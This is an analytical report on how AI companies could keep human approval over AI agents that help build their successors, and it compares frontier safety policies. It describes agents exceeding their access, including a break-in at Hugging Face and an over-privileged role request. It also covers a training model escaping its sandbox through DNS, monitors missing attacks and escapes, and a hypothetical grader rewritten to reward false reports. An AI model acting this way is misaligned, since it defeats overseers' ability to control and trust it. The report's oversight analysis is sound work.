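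A low block rate might mean that the agents rarely misbehave, or that the monitoring misses a lot. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, still got 7% of its artificial attacks past the Claude Code check after Anthropic had strengthened it. If Anthropic's internal monitoring missed 11% of dangerous actions, as the check did in the experiment with testers, and all 20,000 blocks were correct, about 2,500 dangerous actions would have gone through in a month. Neither assumption is safe, since ordinary work differs from a test, but the block rate alone can't rule out a number that large.

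This kind of monitoring isn't strictly an approval point, because work goes ahead unless the software blocks it. It is good at preventing sudden damage. At Anthropic, for example, it stopped Claude from killing processes across about two thousand groups of running programs. Queued deletions would then have shut down training jobs on hundreds of chips.

An agent might take 300 actions to rewrite the grader, such as opening files, editing them and timing the result. The Claude Code check would do little about this, because it flags actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and none of the 300 would qualify. A person who approved each one would probably not notice the problem either.

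### Code changes

A code change groups many actions into one proposal that someone can read before it enters the shared codebase. The reviewer sees which lines changed and whether the tests pass. Until recently, this worked well enough because writing code took longer than reading it.

An Anthropic engineer who spent four hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need 32 hours to read today's code at the same speed, because there is eight times as much of it. Review has become a bottleneck because the engineer has to read faster, skip some of the code or let changes wait. Once Claude's code is as good as its staff's, Anthropic expects them to stop writing code and only review it.

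Claude's automatic review does some of this work. Anthropic tested it on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public chat site. That is useful, since engineers had missed those bugs. But the test covered only bugs that eventually caused a visible incident, and a grader that runs smoothly while rewarding the wrong answers may never cause one.

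The company could require human review only for changes to sensitive files. If the grader is one of them, a person who reads the new code carefully has a good chance of noticing that it no longer uses the full record. Checking the results is less reliable, because a reviewer who read 50 of the 1,000 sample attempts would miss all 20 bad ones more than a third of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Even a reviewer who notices the difference can't tell from the code how much it will change the successor, and the engineer might reasonably argue that 98% agreement is good enough for a large saving in time.

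### Experiments

The company could settle that argument by training two small models, one with each grader, and comparing how often they make false reports. This experiment is the first point at which anyone could see how the new grader affects a model's behaviour.

A small-scale experiment will reveal a difference in false reports only if somebody thinks to measure them. If the agent also designs the experiment, it may well compare speed and overall scores instead, because the engineer asked for speed. A small model might also make false reports too rarely for the difference to show. The approver should therefore check what the experiment will measure, as well as its cost, before it starts.

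The approver also needs to know what the agents can access, even if the company plans to throw the results away. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents running, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and an outside team from METR and Redwood Research spent six days reconstructing how the swarm formed, spread and broke into real systems, even though the team already knew roughly what had happened. No reviewer could have kept up with those agents in real time. A useful approval would have had to come before the agents started and cover how many could run, whether they could communicate and which networks they could use.

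### Training runs

At the start of a training run, the approvers can review the whole plan: the starting model, the data, the graders, the computing budget and the conditions for stopping. Large runs are rare enough for several people to spend days reviewing each one. OpenAI has introduced a review at this stage.

In the grader case, the approvers should receive a list of everything that has changed since the last run. They would probably approve the new grader if its entry were "faster version, 98% agreement with the old one", but probably not if it were "no longer compares the model's report with what it did". Both descriptions are accurate, so whoever writes the list has a great deal of influence over the decision. At a company where AI does most of the writing, the list's writer may be the agent that wrote the grader.

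Approval at the start also covers only the original plan. A large run can last for months, and engineers make adjustments along the way. If the agent's grader replaces the old one in the third week, the run is no longer the one the approvers agreed to. The company would have to stop and ask for approval again when the grader changes.

Anthropic requires some high-risk reinforcement learning environments to stay paused until someone has reviewed them manually. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company recently paused higher-risk environments for several weeks after Claude took unauthorised actions. It built a classifier to monitor them, designed so that training would not encourage the model to evade it. If being caught simply lowers a model's score, training can favour misbehaviour that the monitor doesn't notice. Most of the reinforcement learning has since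 resumed.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports a change of position, since Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause over advancing capabilities as long as it followed its safeguards. Reviewing environments separately, rather than approving a whole run, lets the company hold back the few that worry it and continue with the rest. But this might miss a faulty grader if several environments share it and each reviewer assumes that someone else has checked it.

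### Internal deployment

Before internal deployment, the approvers can test the finished model instead of predicting how it will behave. They might find that it makes more false reports than its predecessor. But if the company has also put the faster grader into its test suite, the tests will give full marks to those false reports, and the new model may look more honest than the old one.

The people who approve a new model are also deciding how fast later research will go, because the model will work on its own successor. Their approval has to specify the conditions of use. Anthropic, for instance, is building controls to keep its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it intends.

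Refusing approval is expensive by this stage. Pretraining a very large model could plausibly cost a billion dollars, and although the company could return to the pretrained model and repeat only the reinforcement learning, it would lose time while competitors carried on. Approval at this point also comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing, when the problems behind this summer's pauses arose. It is useful as a second check on the grader but inadequate as the only one.

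### Standing permissions

With a standing permission, people approve the limits on the work instead of each piece of it, which matters most when something breaks. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster, and in about two hours it found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix. This would normally have taken two or three days, and waiting for a committee's approval would have lost much of the time saved.

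When nobody designs these permissions carefully, people write broad rules to avoid approval requests, as Claude Code's users have done. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. Some 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules such as one that allows anything run through Python. A Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, and Anthropic regards such a rule as essentially equivalent to allowing everything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Most of them were probably tired of the requests. A company that asks its researchers for too many approvals should expect them to find similar shortcuts.

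The Python rule is poorly scoped because it names a tool instead of what the agent may do with it. Research permissions can fail in the same way if they name only a purpose. Permission to "make the training code faster", for example, would cover the rewrite of the grader. A better permission would list the files, data and models that the agent may change, and exclude graders, safety tests and monitoring. The company should also enforce these exclusions through file access, because an agent can misread an instruction. Similarly, Claude Code's automated check is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company.

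The permission also needs a budget, which might limit computing power, the number of agents and, because small changes add up, the total amount of change. An expiry date means somebody has to review the permission even if nothing has gone wrong. Three months might be reasonable for a fast-moving area of research, though there is little evidence for any particular figure.

Some events should end the permission before that date and require a new request. The most important is probably a change of model, because people granted the permission based on what the old model could do and how it behaved. The permission should also end if someone wants to work on an excluded component, let the agent choose its own measure of success, use the results of a toy experiment in a real successor, or give the agent wider access. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data,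 for example, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated check caught the mismatch, but a permission for "billing work" might have covered both levels of access.

A permission can also lapse automatically. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session. A research permission could work the same way, so an agent that repeatedly runs into its limits would have to stop until a person finds out why.

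If the company's permission excludes graders, the agent in the hypothetical case has to ask before its first edit. Of the other approval points, only action-by-action approval would make it ask that early, and that would take 300 requests instead of one. If the permission is vague, the grader rewrite counts as routine and may reach the training run without any human decision. Finding it later would depend on monitoring and records.

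### Whether people would only read reports

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) doubts that human oversight can survive OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI. People would read the results, review AI-written reports and try to check that the agents were still on task. Piper argues that there isn't enough human attention to watch so many agents, and that every internal release speeds up the work, until new reports arrive before anyone has finished reading the last ones. Two years of work might take two weeks, with only an AI's summary as evidence that it had gone well.

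People may be able to stay in charge without following every step, as long as they make the few decisions that matter. Claude Code usage offers some support for this. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions, so they evidently engage more with plans. But a user may reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a hidden fault.

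A more direct test, reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), is less encouraging. In the trial, 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Anthropic randomly chose which option the agent would favour on each judgement call, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Since the choice was random, they weren't following the agent just because it had found the better answer. The trial didn't measure mistakes, since such questions often have more than one reasonable answer, but they are the kind of larger decisions that people are supposed to keep. Human approval may add little if the agent that rewrote the grader also recommends using it.

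The problem could grow with time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. Their position paper draws on automation research, not a study of approvers at AI companies. But one Anthropic employee had already gone about five months without writing any code, and may soon have to judge code that nobody else has read. Mitchell and her co-authors want developers to give overseers' needs the same priority as agents' abilities, which would mean designing tools and working practices that keep people using their judgement.

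Reading a report can be a useful check, however. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR had only Anthropic's internal report to go on for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and they still judged it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". But they were specialists from another organisation whose task was to find weaknesses. An engineer who has to approve a colleague's project within hours is in a very different position. The review also came out on 20 October, about two months after the report, which is slow for a decision that is holding up research.

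Making fewer, larger decisions solves the problem of volume but not the problem of speed. A two-year project with a review every three months has eight reviews. If agents do the same work in two weeks, those reviews fall within ten working days, a little over a day apart. People can have even three days between reviews only if the agents wait. The company would then be deliberately making people the slowest part of the process and giving up some of the speed it wanted from automation. Anthropic accepted a delay of this kind when it paused its riskier training environments, but only after something had gone wrong. Routine delays would be much harder to accept with a competitor close behind and no sign of trouble.

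## What company safety policies require

A frontier safety policy lets a company decide in advance what would make it stop. No large company's policy requires anyone to approve a model just because AI helped build it. The policies apply when a model becomes good enough at AI research or, at three companies, when progress becomes fast enough, and most of them then restrict something other than the research.

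METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. Six treated automated AI research as a danger in its own right: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a coding start-up. All of these except Amazon's also set conditions for halting development. Three other policies, including Meta's, set such conditions but had no threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

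### Anthropic's affirmative cases

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 repeated the company's original promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In March 2025, the company had split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could make models improve dramatically faster.

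Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" for safety whether a model was below or above the AI R&D-4 threshold. If the model was below it, the company had to argue that the model was still far enough away, and passing a fixed set of tests was no longer enough. If the model was above it, the company had to identify the most pressing risks from a model that pursued goals its developers did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them. The second requirement mattered more for successor models, because a model with bad goals that did research could pass those goals on to them. However, this requirement applied only if the company could tell that a model had crossed the threshold.

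In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but conceded that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 the same day, having promised at the launch of Opus 4.5 to write one for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. In effect, Anthropic had started making the argument its policy required for models above the threshold while maintaining that its own models were still below it. This was sensible, since an unnecessary report does far less harm than a missed danger.

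### What version 3 changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. At the threshold for automated research, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models have not acquired dangerous goals and that even malicious insiders could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hopes to meet this standard but "cannot commit" to doing so alone.

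Anthropic argued that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument has some force, though any company in a race could use it to justify any decision to continue.

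Risk Reports now serve many of the functions that the affirmative cases did. Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, with its evidence on its models' capabilities and behavior, the protections in place, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The reports also cover models used only internally if those models pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. At a minimum, the reports must include any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

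This is an improvement in one respect, because the reports are due whether or not anyone can agree that a model has crossed a line. But they don't have to be published before the work begins. If Anthropic decides between reports that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy doesn't prohibit the model from writing its successor's training code during those 30 days. In the next report, the company must review how it made the decision and whether the decision still seems reasonable.

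The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, cautiously welcomed the rewrite. Its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not follow. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, and raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

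### A threshold that measures the company

Version 3.0 also made the threshold harder to reach. Automating entry-level work is no longer enough. The threshold is now met if Anthropic's models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI brings about a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

In February, Anthropic described this acceleration as compressing two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean a doubling of researchers' productivity or a doubling of progress itself. In version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic specified that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities. The policy's example starts with a year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which multiplies effective compute by 9. Two such years multiply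 it by 81, so a company that achieves an 81-fold gain in one year has doubled its pace. If compute still grows only threefold that year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. That is three years of algorithmic progress in one, the tripling that Cotra derived.

The doubling is measured against two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. In July, version 3.4 specified that AI contributions that only keep progress steady do not meet the threshold. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate because good ideas were running out, and AI restored it to the old rate, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, but the threshold would not be met because the overall pace had not increased. Anthropic reasons that it wants to catch the start of dramatic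 recursive self-improvement, and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway one. The choice is defensible for that purpose, but it means that AI could take over most of the work of building successors without ever triggering the rule.

Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". On 6 November, Cotra judged from METR's report that the company had already crossed it, and four days later Anthropic reached the same conclusion in an amendment to its share prospectus. Zinner points out that Anthropic still did not think its newest model, Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, although the company called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because Anthropic did not base its conclusion that it had crossed the threshold on current models.

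### What meeting the threshold required

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its plan for this stage consists of extra work on safety and security:

- ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI then searches for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data at odds with Claude's published constitution
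- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, including attempts to fool the tests themselves
- internal attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than its outside bug hunters do
- Risk Reports on all of this, with outside review

The logs could be very useful for finding AI work that nobody approved. But nothing on the list requires a person's approval before Claude works on its successor.

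Some of the stricter duties may not apply yet either. Anthropic attaches them to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. A company can double its pace without any one model being responsible, which is roughly what Anthropic says has happened. On a literal reading, Anthropic has met the threshold but has no model to which those duties apply.

Even once Anthropic has a highly capable model, its policy requires delay in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic must match them before it proceeds. Neither rule applies when a competitor is close behind and has weak protections, which is when the pressure to cut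 corners would be greatest. In other cases, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing, and version 3.1 of the policy explicitly allows it to.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI, by contrast, has a rule for stopping development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of ability at AI self-improvement. (This is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI set about rewriting the framework in 2026 and added guidelines for training runs.)

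A model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent better than any human scientist, or by several months in which a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024.

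For self-improvement, OpenAI's framework specifically requires tighter security at High and a halt to further development at Critical until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The difference follows from how OpenAI defines the levels across all its risk categories. A High capability makes an existing kind of harm more likely, usually because someone outside the company gains access to the model, so OpenAI concentrates on safeguards before release and on preventing theft in the meantime. A Critical capability creates a new kind of threat, and the model may be dangerous even before release. In the case of self-improvement, OpenAI treats High as a warning that AI development may be starting to accelerate, which should give it time to invest in safety research and security. By Critical, new risks could appear faster than people can find and address them.

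This logic suits biological weapons better than self-improvement. An engineer using a High biology model inside OpenAI is unlikely to start an epidemic by accident, so it makes sense to focus on who else can use it. But a model reaches High at self-improvement because OpenAI's own researchers use it, and the High level does not restrict that use. The framework is stricter about hacking, where High requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) before any large-scale internal deployment. It also lists a report on such safeguards as a possible response when a model with any High capability can work autonomously for long periods. A company worried about faults passing to successors would want the same safeguards for every High self-improvement model.

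The speed test for Critical is also much more demanding than Anthropic's. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a generation at Critical speed, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. At the 1.9-fold acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, a 20-week generation would take about ten and a half weeks. A company could meet Anthropic's threshold and still have to become more than two and a half times as fast to meet OpenAI's, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ. If the "several months" needed for confirmation means three, the company would have built about three generations at Critical speed before the test required it to stop. OpenAI would therefore have to rely on recognising a superhuman research agent early, which depends heavily on judgement.

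That judgement starts from automated tests. OpenAI compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. If the results are unclear, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as outside testing or expert attacks on the model. A separate Safeguards Report describes how severe harm could come about, how well each protection works and what risk remains. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance what its AI can do.

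The August restrictions on Astra were the closest thing to a test of the Critical rule, although they concerned hacking. OpenAI reduced the work but did not end it. Because the evidence was preliminary, this doesn't show that the company broke its rule, but it suggests that "halt" may mean less than a full stop.

OpenAI can also lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, admit the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer. This exception makes some sense for weapons, because withholding help achieves little if people can get it freely from a rival's model. It makes less sense for self-improvement, because a rival's weak safeguards would not reduce the damage if OpenAI lost control of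 its own model.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to addressing approval for internal use. Written to comply with Californian and European law, it treats self-improvement as one route to loss of control. Its middle tier for that risk includes models that could insert "subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review" into software. An approver should worry about this ability when a model writes its successor's training code. If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI may approve the model for continued development and internal use, and it records why and what might make the justification fail. Again, this approval is based on the model's own risks, and nobody has to approve the specific changes it makes to its successor.

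### Google DeepMind's rule for internal use

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets two thresholds, called critical capability levels, for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

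The acceleration level comes closer than anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies to being based on what a model has contributed. The February 2025 version covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate development, and gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example. Version 3.0 dropped both the "can" and the number, so a model that could transform research no longer qualifies until it has done so. This is a mixed improvement for controlling successors. It directs attention to actual use, but the company has to wait until that use has had a large effect, and by then the successors may exist.

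At these levels, Google DeepMind requires a safety case before large-scale internal deployment as well as before release. This is the clearest approval point in the three leading companies' policies. Anthropic's Risk Report can come after large-scale internal use begins, and OpenAI's High level for self-improvement does not specifically require a safety argument for internal use. The reach of Google DeepMind's requirement depends on what counts as large-scale. A small team could use a model below that scale to write a grader, which could change what a successor learns about honesty.

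The framework also calls for stronger security, roughly level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level 4 should keep out most attacks by the most capable states. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has been unwilling to commit itself regardless of what its competitors do. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it warned that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

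### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

The other large companies' rules are less extensive, at least in the versions that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers. Microsoft includes AI research under "advanced autonomy", rates a model's risk there as low, medium, high or critical, and sets conditions for halting development. It prefers qualitative levels because they leave room for judgement while the science is still developing. Amazon's threshold is a model that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. Amazon would apply safeguards before deploying such a model, but has no condition for halting development. The model could therefore keep helping to build its successor after crossing the threshold, as long as Amazon did not release it without adequate safeguards.

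Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches a critical risk that the company cannot mitigate, but its threat scenarios concern hacking and chemical and biological weapons. A model that automated all of Meta's AI research would not trigger the rule unless it also made one of those harms possible.

xAI covers loss of control but has no threshold for AI research. It relies more heavily on benchmark scores than most companies do, including a test of how often a model lies under pressure, and describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". A dishonesty score is relevant to whether a model should build successors, but it can't reveal whether the model is capable of doing so or what it has already changed.

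| Policy | Threshold for AI research | What it restricts | Evidence demanded | Room to proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress | Nothing directly; adds security, logging and testing | A Risk Report every three to six months | Delay is compulsory only in two situations involving competitors |
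| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Like giving every researcher a strong engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Security | A Capabilities Report | Weaker safeguards if a rival has a comparable model without them |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Further development | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | The same clause about rivals |
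| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress, or it could automate any Google AI research team | Release, large internal deployments and security | A safety case | The earlier 2025 version made adoption depend partly on other companies |
| Microsoft (as of December 2025) | A level of advanced autonomy, which includes AI research | Release and development | A capability assessment | Qualitative levels leave much to judgement |
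| Amazon (as of December 2025) | Full automation of AI research and development | Release | Capability tests | No condition for halting development |
| Meta (as of December 2025) | None | Nothing on this ground | None on this ground | No limit to exceed |
| xAI (as of December 2025) | None; covers loss of control instead | Release | Benchmark scores | Thresholds that it "may" use |

### Capability or contribution

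AI's part in building a model is neither necessary nor sufficient to trigger the rules in these policies. If the agent that rewrote the grader to stop checking whether a model had told the truth ran on a model below the thresholds, none of the policies would require anyone to approve the change. OpenAI's Critical rule would apply in full to a successor that turned out to be a superhuman researcher, even if people had written every line of it by hand.

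There are good reasons to regulate the finished model. A model that can help design weapons is equally dangerous whether a person or an AI wrote its training code, and testers can examine it without reconstructing the thousands of decisions that went into making it. A rule based on capabilities is also harder to evade by describing AI work as human work. These reasons are strongest when the main danger is misuse by outsiders, but much weaker when the danger is that one model has corrupted the next, because the earlier model may have corrupted the tests too.

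The rules on the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are a partial exception. At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, these rules explicitly apply only when AI is a cause of the faster progress, so AI's contribution matters. But both companies measure the combined effect of all AI work, which doesn't help in deciding how to treat a single AI-written grader.

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, that covers models that could manipulate how their successors are trained or the evidence about their successors' safety. For that threshold, it recommends a strong argument that models will not carry out such sabotage, probably supported by code review and limits on what models can access. For the automated-research threshold, it also recommends that assessors consider whether AI has tampered with much of the key evidence. These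 passages are the most relevant in any of the policies to approving AI contributions. They describe what a company should be able to argue, but leave the company to decide which contributions someone must sign off.

Some approvals may take place in practice even though they are not in the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on a review process before internal deployment, and lists code reviews among the measures that can block a model's actions. When a report describes a protection, Anthropic must either follow that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It could therefore weaken such a review without breaching the policy, as long as it disclosed the change and made a strong attempt to avoid a significant lasting increase in risk.

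The first explicit limit on using a new model to build its successor came from outside the policy. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He also announced a voluntary limit, which *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Anthropic is delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei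 wants the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic had added none of this to its policy by 2 December, when it still listed version 3.4 as the latest (Anthropic, 2026). Rules on pace may follow soon, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a separate framework for them.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI development to stop, finds the 14-day wait in Anthropic's pledge almost laughably short. Even if it took six more generations of Claude to reach the capabilities he fears, the waits would add up to only 84 days. The real delay would probably be shorter, because the previous model can continue the research during each wait, much as other models took up most of the computing power that OpenAI withdrew from Astra. A waiting period could be valuable if people used it to test the new model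 and decide what it may work on. But Anthropic's pledge sets only the length of the wait, so the model can start work on its successor on the fifteenth day without anyone's approval.

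## OpenAI's review before a training run

OpenAI has published something closer to an approval procedure than Anthropic's pledge, which sets a delay that does not end in a decision. Under OpenAI's guidelines, dated 28 September 2026, the team behind a large reinforcement learning run must argue in writing that the run is safe, another employee must look for flaws in the argument, and any one of several senior leaders can refuse to approve the run. OpenAI wrote the guidelines after halting training twice in one summer.

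### The August pause

On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI attributed the first halt to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July and to early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Some of the paused training had restarted by then, but the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned was still on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company first wanted to use smaller runs and tests to see how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

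The Preparedness Framework was of little use for that decision because it classifies models by their capabilities, and no model exists before a training run starts. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, OpenAI said it needed "a broader approach" that would extend beyond the framework. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz suspects this misalignment was the main reason for the slowdown. If so, it made sense to review training itself, because models pick up such behaviour during training.

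Not everyone believed the explanation. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, collected reactions from people who asked what evidence outsiders could check, since only OpenAI can see the work behind "hardened and red-teamed". Some suspected that the delay was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders cannot easily rule this out, but a delay was an expensive form of marketing for a company whose quarterly operating loss had just grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion and whose investors already thought its revenue was growing too slowly.

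### The September escape

The second halt came after one of OpenAI's own safety cases failed. *What Would It Take to Restart?* (Zinner, 2026) reconstructs the incident from the company's report. On 20 September, a research model in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post from a set of clues. It was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The model found that it could still reach the service that turns website names into network addresses, and used that service to pass questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly named the capital of France, the model sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues about the author.

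The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring detected the escape in this run but missed escapes in some others, because the monitor sometimes took a useless reply as a sign that the model had failed to get out. A separate detector for this kind of suspicious traffic had been set up to ignore the environment where the escape took place.

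The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and somebody was looking into it three minutes later. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed. Staff were then unsure whether to stop it, and the run continued until about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI responded by pausing all training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Zinner points out that the published summary of the safety case covers containing the model and detecting an escape, but not how to respond to one.

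### What the training team has to argue

Eight days after the escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The word "continuing" matters because a run can change a great deal after it starts. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and says it can't yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

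*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) is about safety cases for deploying a system in a given context. A model in training changes with every step, unlike a reactor, whose design stays the same while engineers make the safety case for it. A safety case written in the first week of training therefore has to cover a model that nobody has seen yet.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, gives the fullest account of the steps. The team has to cover three subjects.

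Under alignment training, the team explains how it has kept the run from teaching bad behaviour. People and software both review the training data, and the team adjusts its graders. Agents look for and repair faulty environments, in which a model could earn a high score without doing the task properly. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. An agent that repairs a training environment is contributing to a successor, and a mistake would affect what the successor learns, so a good safety case would list agents' repairs alongside the changes people made.

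Containment covers the sandbox and the research infrastructure around it. The team protects both with several layers of security, and testers continually attack them to find weaknesses. OpenAI also wants tamper-proof records of everything agents do in training, evaluation and internal deployment, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident.

The guidelines call for a monitoring system that catches nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, and a deadline for responding to each priority alert.

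The requirement covers reinforcement learning but not pretraining, even though models also filter and write pretraining data. A model could therefore shape much of what its successor is trained on before the first safety case is due.

### The dissenting report

When the safety case is finished, another employee looks for weaknesses in its argument, estimates the risk independently, and presents the findings in a dissenting report. The training team has to reply to the report.

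This is the most original part of the procedure, and it could have exposed the faulty grader in the hypothetical case. A dissenter who asks for only the attempts on which the old and new graders disagree gets 20 records, which might take an afternoon to read. In all 20, the model has reported a test it never ran.

The dissenter needs the raw attempts and both sets of scores, because someone who receives only the finished safety case can criticise its reasoning but can't discover what it leaves out. The dissenter also needs enough time. The choice of person matters too, because a colleague who expects to join the training team next month has a reason to be gentle. In 卜's account, the team must answer the objections, but the senior leaders, rather than the person who raised them, judge whether the answers are good enough.

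### The leaders who can refuse

Those leaders include the head of research or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the senior managers in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

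That gives a research leader a personal reason to take the safety case seriously. It also creates two problems. The leader responsible for a run may be one of the people reviewing it, so one of the three approvals may come from someone who badly wants it to go ahead. And a manager whose performance review suffers after an incident has a reason to dismiss the next one as a glitch. The guidelines limit the second problem somewhat. After a serious incident, OpenAI is supposed to publish its findings, and during the investigation employees can apply to see the original records and samples of the misaligned model's output.

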